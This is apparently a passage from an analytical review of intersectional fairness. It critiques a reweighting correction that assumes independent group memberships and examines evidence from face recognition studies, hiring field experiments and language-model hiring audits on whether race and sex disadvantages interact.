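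Three datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could test them by repeating the experiment on random subsets of 4,904 records from Adult. If reweighting fell short there too, sample size would be the more likely cause.

### Weak correlations between small groups

Two group memberships can be strongly dependent but only weakly correlated when one of the groups is small. Suppose a tenth of the people in a dataset are Black, a third are women, and half of the Black people are women. There are 50% more Black women than there would be if the two memberships were independent, but the correlation between the memberships is only 0.12. An analyst looking at a heat map of correlations would probably regard this pair as nearly independent.

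Racial categories are an extreme case because each person in these datasets has one recorded race, so the dependence ratio of any two racial groups is zero. Yet if two groups each make up 1% of the data, their correlation is only −0.01, which would not be statistically significant in a dataset as small as COMPAS. Some of the weak correlations that Diana and Tolbert report may also be between mutually exclusive groups.

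This violation does little harm, because the method does not need a retention rate for people of two races if there are none. But it means nobody in the experiments belongs to more than two of the groups, one for race and one for sex. The experiments therefore do not depend on larger sets of memberships being mutually independent, which pairwise tests could not establish. They also do not test the method in the case where it would be most useful, when people belong to many overlapping groups and there are too many intersections to count.

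The drop in significant pairs among positives is also weak evidence of independence, because there are fewer positives than records and the test therefore has less power. If a quarter of the records are positive, a correlation has to be twice as strong to reach significance among them as it would among all records.

### Bias without interaction

Diana and Tolbert simulated bias using the method's own assumption about how disadvantages combine. They drew one retention rate per group and describe no separate rate for any intersection. The first version of their paper defines a person's chance of passing the filter as the product of the rates for all the person's groups. A Black woman would therefore pass through one filter for race and another for sex, like an applicant at the firm with two biased screeners.

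The experiments test dependent memberships but not interacting disadvantages, so they do not show how the method would handle a recruiter who was especially likely to overlook Black women.

The choice of outcomes also makes it hard to detect failures at intersections. Diana and Tolbert report accuracy for everyone and for single groups, such as Black people and women, but not for Black women. A model could be too harsh on Black women and too lenient on white women while its accuracy for all women stayed about the same. This is a serious gap for a method designed to correct bias at intersections, and they could easily have reported results for each combination of race and sex on the larger datasets.

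Two other comparisons are missing. The first is with a version of the method that estimates a retention rate for each intersection directly. Adult has five racial categories and two sexes, so this version would estimate only ten rates, and at least the larger intersections have plenty of data. Comparing the two versions would show how much the independence assumption worsens results when it is false and how much it improves them when data are scarce.

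The other is a model trained on the unbiased sample alone. A logistic regression might do quite well with Adult's 7,800 unbiased records, in which case the biased data would add little. The "unbiased" model in the experiments can't be used to test this, because its training set was as large as the biased dataset. SMOTE and undersampling are weak baselines because they had no access to the unbiased sample, and Diana and Tolbert acknowledge that they are naive.

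Diana and Tolbert conclude that their method "still performed admirably" when the data did not satisfy the independence assumption, which is a fair description of its overall accuracy. Molina and Loiseau's census results also suggest that calculations from single attributes can tolerate some dependence. But to find out how much dependence a correction can tolerate, an analyst needs to know exactly how dependence enters the formula.

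### An exact formula for the error

The size of the error follows from the same application of Bayes' rule that Diana and Tolbert use to prove Lemma 2.3. This version keeps the dependence instead of assuming it away. Let K₊ be the dependence ratio among all positives and K_R the ratio among the positives that the filter retains:

K₊ = Pr(A and B | +) / [Pr(A | +) × Pr(B | +)]

K_R = Pr(A and B | R, +) / [Pr(A | R, +) × Pr(B | R, +)]

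By definition, the share of people in both groups equals the dependence ratio times the product of the two single-group shares, both before and after filtering. Using this in the proof leads to the earlier expression for people in both groups, with one extra factor:

true retention rate = (K_R / K₊) × (β_A × β_B / β_0).

The second bracket is Diana and Tolbert's formula, so the error depends only on K_R / K₊. This holds for any pattern of membership and any retention rates above zero, and for more than two groups if K compares the share of people in all the groups with the product of the single-group shares.

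The same factor, K_R / K₊, determines how many people the correction restores. Each survivor who belongs to both groups has a weight of one divided by the formula's rate, so these weights add up to the true number of such people times K_R / K₊. If the factor is 0.5, the weighted data represent only half of them.

Memberships can therefore be strongly dependent without causing any error, as long as the filter leaves the dependence ratio unchanged. So Diana and Tolbert cannot tell whether their correction is accurate by comparing correlations in the whole dataset with correlations among the positives. They would need to compare the positives before and after filtering.

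### A check with employment figures

Employment statistics can illustrate the formula on real people, if being employed takes the place of surviving the filter and every adult counts as a positive. In 2024, 60.1% of adults had a job, along with 55.2% of women and 22.7% of people with a disability. The formula predicts an employment rate of

0.552 × 0.227 / 0.601 = 20.9%

for women with a disability. The actual rate was 20.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts. The error is tiny because the dependence ratio was close to 1 among all adults and changed very little among the employed.

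Age and disability are a harder test because more than twice as many people are both old and disabled as the product rule predicts. About 18% of people aged 65 or over have a job, so the formula predicts an employment rate of about 7% for older people with a disability. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population by disability status and age*, 1.375 million of 17.03 million such people were employed in 2024, or about 8%. The formula therefore misses by only about one percentage point, although the calculation is rough because it combines figures from different years. The error is small because the ratio of the actual overlap to the predicted overlap is large both among all adults and among workers, so most of it cancels.

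Many older people are retired by choice, so not all unemployment should be treated as bias. The figures show only that a high dependence ratio in the population does not by itself make the formula badly wrong.

### Dependent memberships and interacting disadvantages

The table below uses the earlier example with 1,000 positives to compare the two ways the correction can fail. The middle column changes who belongs to which group but keeps the original retention rates, which are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 for the first four rows, in order. The last column uses the original memberships but lowers the retention rate for people in both groups to 0.2.

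| | Original example | Dependent memberships | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in neither group | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Positives in the first group only | 400 | 350 | 400 |
| Positives in the second group only | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Positives in both groups | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Survivors in both groups | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| β_0 | 0.81 | 0.815 | 0.79 |
| β_A | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| β_B | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.35 |
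| Retention rate from the formula, both groups | 0.4 | 0.355 | 0.301 |
| True retention rate, both groups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| K₊ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| K_R | 1 | 1.69 | 0.66 |
| People in both groups after weighting | 100 | 169 | 66 |

With dependent memberships, the formula gives 0.355 instead of 0.4, so the weighted data contain 169 people who belong to both groups instead of 150. The formula counts much of the first group's disadvantage twice, because three-quarters of the second group now also belong to the first, and the second group's retention rate of 0.425 already includes that disadvantage.

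With an interaction, the formula gives 0.301 instead of 0.2, so the weights restore only 66 of the 100 people in both groups. Their extra disadvantage lowers each group's retention rate, but the effect is limited because the rate is an average over everyone in the group. In the first group, for example, people who aren't in the second outnumber those who are by four to one.

In this example, interaction causes a larger error than dependence, with a shortfall of 34% compared with an excess of 13%. The correction still helps in both cases, since without it the biased data would contain only 60 of the 150 people in one case and 20 of the 100 in the other. But under an interaction, the training data's effective count of the missing group would still be about a third too low after correction, and this group has the greatest disadvantage.

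The comparison depends on how much dependence and interaction the example contains. Suppose we vary the dependence but keep the group sizes of 500 and 200 and the original retention rates. If the dependence ratio among positives is 1.04, as it is between sex and disability, the correction overcounts people who belong to both groups by about 1%. At 1.74, the ratio between being Black and being poor, it overcounts them by about 20%. If the whole second group lies inside the first, which is the strongest positive dependence possible here, it overcounts them by 28%. If the groups hardly overlap, it undercounts the few people in both by about 20%.

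Dependence alone therefore has a limited effect at these retention rates, but the effect of interaction has no such limit. If only 4 of the 100 people who belong to both groups are retained in the original example, the weights restore about 18. If none are retained, the weights restore none, because there is nobody to reweight.

The two errors can also offset each other. If memberships are dependent as in the middle column and the retention rate for people in both groups is 0.2, the formula gives 0.217. The weighted data then contain 138 of the 150 people, a shortfall of only 8%. Dependence lowers the estimated rate and the interaction lowers the true rate, so the two remain close. The interaction is also easier to see in the single-group rates, because people in both groups now make up most of the second group. The method is at greater risk of error when an intersection is a small part of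 every group it belongs to.

### What an analyst can check

An analyst can always calculate K_R, because it requires only the biased data, which are plentiful. A value far from 1 shows that the assumption about retained positives is false, but not why. In the interaction example, K_R is 0.66 because the filter is unusually harsh on people who belong to both groups. It could also be 0.66 because few people belonged to both groups before filtering, which would require a different correction.

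To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs K₊, which requires counting the people who belong to both groups among the unbiased positives. The count is mostly noise if there are very few of them, and if there are enough, the analyst could estimate their retention rate directly without assuming independence.

An unbiased sample as small as the one from COMPAS falls between these extremes. Suppose people in both groups make up a tenth of the positives, as in the original example, and half of the records are positive. A sample of 800 would contain about 40 positives who belong to both groups, and that number would typically vary by about 6 between samples. A sample of that size is barely large enough to detect an interaction that halves their retention rate. If people in both groups were a tenth as common, the sample would contain about four such positives, and the analyst would have to rely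 on outside evidence about whether the disadvantages interact.

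## Whether disadvantages interact in practice

Suppose an employer accepts 50% of applicants who belong to neither of two groups, 40% of those in the first group only and 30% of those in the second only. If the penalties of 10 and 20 points add, the predicted rate for people in both groups is 20%. If the relative rates of four-fifths and three-fifths multiply instead, the predicted rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24%.

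If the actual rate is 22%, people who belong to both groups do better than adding the effects predicts and worse than multiplying them predicts. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts 22.2%, which leaves almost no interaction on that scale. Anyone who claims an interaction therefore has to state which scale they are using.

Some interactions appear on all three scales. For example, a rate of 15% would be below the prediction on each scale. If being a woman helps white applicants but hurts Black applicants, no rescaling of the rates can remove the reversal.

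### *Gender Shades*

The best-known example of a strong interaction is *Gender Shades* (2018), the study of commercial face recognition that Kong discusses. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' programs classified the sex of African and European members of parliament from photographs. Face++'s program misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour made almost no difference for men but a difference of 28.5 points for women. Adding the separate effects of skin colour and sex gives an expected error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, and multiplying them gives about 5%, both far below the measured rate.

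IBM's results depend more on whether one adds or multiplies the effects of skin color and gender. Its program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while adding the effects predicts 18.8%. Multiplying them predicts an impossible 284%, because the program misclassified only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, the baseline group.

The companies soon improved their programs. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, did much worse, with error rates of 31% and 22.5%. The original figures are therefore evidence only about the products tested, as they were at the time.

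### Hiring experiments in Europe

In a field experiment on hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly vary details such as the applicant's name. They usually measure callbacks, meaning replies that show interest, such as an interview invitation.

*The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020) reports on more than 19,000 applications to employers in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The researchers sent one application to each vacancy and varied the applicant's sex and ethnic background. The callback rates below come from the study, and the predictions are a new calculation that adds the penalties:

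| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Adding predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | 3% | 60% | 49% | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| Software developer | 15% | 56% | 61% | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| Sales representative | 37% | 30% | 35% | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| Cook | 45% | 45% | 43% | 31% | 32% | 29% |
| Store assistant | 66% | 15% | 29% | 14% | 18% | 28% |
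| Receptionist | 73% | 26% | 41% | 23% | 27% | 38% |
| Payroll clerk | 75% | 16% | 28% | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| Hairdresser | 88% | 39% | 41% | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| All | | 34% | 39% | 26% | 28% | 31% |

Across all occupations, minority women did 3 points worse than adding the separate effects of minority status and sex would predict. The study's regressions split the minority applicants into four groups, and none of these groups showed a significant interaction with sex when occupation was left out of the comparison.

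The results differ for store assistants, receptionists and payroll clerks, jobs in which most workers are women. Callback rates were 12 to 15 points higher for majority women than for majority men, but only 4 points higher for minority women than for minority men. Minority women's rates were 8 to 11 points lower than adding the effects of gender and minority status predicts, and multiplying them gives nearly the same predictions. By a rough calculation, each of these three shortfalls is more than twice its standard error. But picking out three occupations after seeing the results overstates the evidence, and the shortfall among hairdressers was only 4 points.

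The study also fitted a regression that lets the effects of race and sex vary with the share of women in an occupation. It estimated that Black women's callback rate is about 11 points below majority women's in every kind of occupation. Black men's rate is about 21 points below majority men's where 15% of workers are women, but only 4 points below where 88% are. The racial gap is therefore larger among men than among women in occupations with few women, and smaller in occupations with many. These differences nearly cancel, so the average interaction for Black applicants was only 1.4 points and not significant.

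This result is relevant to Curry's argument about Black men. The subordinate male target hypothesis implies that minority men face the most discrimination, and the study rejects this as a general rule. But in male-dominated jobs, the estimates for Black applicants fit the hypothesis. The experiment included few such jobs, so the figure of 21 points is uncertain.

### Hiring experiments in the United States

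In the largest recent American experiment on college graduates, Black men fared worst. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They report how far each group's callback rate was from white men's, in percentage points. The predictions are again a new calculation:

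| Type of job | White women | Black men | Black women | Adding predicts for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | −3.3 | −5.1 | −4.6 | −8.4 |
| Business and finance | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Sales | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Office and administration | +0.5 | −1.7 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| All | −0.4 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 |

A cumulative model, in which each subordinate identity adds a further penalty, predicts that Black women would get the fewest callbacks, but they did so only in office jobs. In management jobs, white women got 18% fewer callbacks than white men, and Black men got 28% fewer. Black women's gap was little more than half the sum of these two gaps. Multiplying the two groups' relative callback rates predicts 41% fewer callbacks for Black women, but their gap was no larger than Black men's.

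The gap for Hispanic women in management was also smaller than adding the two penalties would predict, at 2.2 points rather than 7.3. These results look more like an advantage that employers reserve for white men than like two separate penalties.

In *How Race and Unemployment Shape Labor Market Opportunities*, Pedulla (2016) offers "muted congruence" as one explanation for such patterns. If people hold similar stereotypes about two groups, belonging to the second adds little to the penalty for belonging to the first. He tested this on Black and unemployed applicants, so applying it to race and sex is speculative.

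The evidence for an interaction in management is suggestive but not strong. The departure for Black women is only about twice its standard error, by a rough calculation, and the departures in the other rows are weaker still. Braun and colleagues also used only two names for each group. The names for Black women were Kiara Banks and Jasmin Booker, and people are less likely to recognise those first names as Black than some others. The surnames strengthen the signal, but any employers who missed it would make the gap for Black women look smaller than it is, which could be mistaken for an interaction in their favour.

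In another large experiment, economists sent 84,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies between 2019 and 2021, for entry-level jobs that did not require a degree. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) reports that they aimed to sample 125 vacancies from each company, each in a different county. According to HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers* (2024), employers contacted applicants with white female names most often and those with Black female names least often. Women therefore did better than men among white applicants and worse than men among Black applicants. No change of scale can remove this reversal, but the ranking does not show how large it was, and the economists found little sex discrimination overall.

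The two experiments covered different kinds of jobs, so both rankings could be right. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American experiments totaling 243,202 applications. On average, men got about 3% fewer callbacks than women among white applicants and about 1% more among Black applicants. Neither difference was statistically significant, and for Black applicants the plausible range ran from 10% fewer callbacks for men to 13% more. The data show no sign of a large average interaction on the multiplicative scale, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

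Park and Oh found that white women's advantage grew with the share of women in an occupation, with no significant trend for Black women. This alone is weak evidence of an interaction, because they had nearly twice as many white applications as Black ones, and the same trend could have reached significance only in the larger group. But the European experiment found the same pattern and tested the difference directly for Black applicants, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

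Other identities can combine more simply. *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring Discrimination?* (Eames, 2025) describes an experiment that added "they/them" pronouns to some applications. Nonbinary applicants with male and female names faced similar levels of discrimination. Employers penalised nonbinary applicants with female names in male-dominated jobs and those with male names in female-dominated jobs, as they did other applicants.

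### Language models that screen applicants

Researchers audit language models in much the same way, but many test race and sex only separately. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. No later model significantly favoured white or male names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured female names by 5.8, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

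GPT-5.4-mini's result does not show that it treats Black women and Black men alike. The employer in the earlier table of 1,000 applicants also had no gap by race or by sex, yet accepted 70% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Gao and colleagues report the race and sex gaps separately, but their profiles covered all four combinations, so they could settle the question with the same responses. They also found that models that favour Black names tend to favour female names, but this pattern across models is not evidence of how race and sex combine within any one model.

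*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, tested for interactions between race and sex within individual models. It found significant interactions for two configurations of Gemini, "fast" and "slow", when they rated well-qualified candidates in human resources (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). These tests were exploratory, and each used only about 108 ratings across six groups. If 40 such tests were run at the 5% level, about two would be expected to be significant by chance.

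The design of an audit can also affect its findings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, examined Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They traced the bias they found mainly to labels that stated a person's demographic group, whereas Gao and colleagues signalled race and sex only through names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that these effects of audit method are comparable in size to demographic bias.

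A surprising result for an intersectional group can occur without an interaction. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight groups defined by sex, race and education, and finds that white men without degrees are rated lowest in credit, hiring and rental housing. The separate effects in this audit favoured women, Black applicants and people with degrees, so simply adding them also puts white men without degrees last. A cumulative model that ranked identities by their usual social status would have put Black women without degrees last, but that error would come from assuming the direction of each effect, not from adding the effects.

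Legal thresholds can create a similar confusion. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend flagging a model when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. If a model selected women at 85% of men's rate and Black applicants at 85% of white applicants' rate, and these ratios multiplied exactly, it would pass both single-attribute checks. But it would select Black women at 72% of white men's rate and fail the intersectional check, even though there was no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

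### Individual cases that appear only in a joint test

Averages can also miss discrimination against particular people. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, look for individual cases among 21,790 applicants to American law schools. For a non-white applicant, their method works as follows:

1. Use a causal model to estimate the grades and test score the applicant would have had if they were white.
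2. Find 15 non-white applicants who resemble the real applicant, and 15 white applicants who resemble the estimated one.
3. Compare the rejection rates of the two sets, and count a possible case of discrimination if the first is higher.

Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the admissions decisions with a rule they wrote, which combines grades and test scores and accepts only 2.3% of applicants. The cases therefore reflect how race and sex affect grades and scores according to the causal model, not what any law school did.

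Non-white women were tested for disadvantage in two ways. With separate tests for race and sex, a woman counted as a case only if she was at a disadvantage both as a non-white applicant and as a woman. The joint test treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute. The separate tests found 8 cases, and the joint test found those 8 and 122 more.

Most of the difference between these figures probably comes from requiring proof on both attributes, so they are not strong evidence of interaction. For the 122 women, the comparison by race gave average rejection rates of 93% and 23%, while the comparison by sex gave 96% and 94%. A test for race alone would probably have found many of them. Alvarez and Ruggieri attribute the difference to the stronger influence of race, and note that lawyers often advise claimants to rely on the dominant attribute for this reason.

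The result shows that a legal rule can fail to protect people even when their disadvantages do not interact. For example, a claimant who had to prove both race and sex discrimination would lose if nearly all of her disadvantage came from race.

### What a high additive share can hide

*Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, which uses MAIHDA, attributes 86% of the variance between intersections to additive effects and 14% to interactions. Few intersections departed significantly from the additive prediction, but one had a relatively large interaction.

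In *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities*, a study of about 10,600 students in Germany, differences between intersections accounted for 6% to 8% of the variance in depressive symptoms, stress and exhaustion. The rest was between students in the same intersection, so even knowing a group's exact average would help little in predicting any one member's mental health.

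An additive share of 86% is a good reason to use an additive model when estimating many averages from scarce data, but not to assume that the model fits a particular group. Evans and colleagues warn that if 383 of 384 intersections follow the additive pattern, a large interaction in the remaining one can go undetected in the summary figures.

One intersection could be far from its additive prediction even when the additive share of the variance between intersections is 95%. If the 384 intersections are the same size and one departs from its prediction by d, it adds about d² / 384 to that variance. This amounts to 5% of the variance when d is about 4.4 times the standard deviation between intersections.

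Shrinkage makes such a group even harder to find when the group is small. Evans and colleagues recommend checking the interaction for each intersection as well as the summary figures, but they caution that a small sample may not reveal a real interaction. One such exception matters more for Diana and Tolbert's correction than a good average fit, because the correction leaves too few people in any intersection that the filter treats more harshly than the correction's formula predicts.
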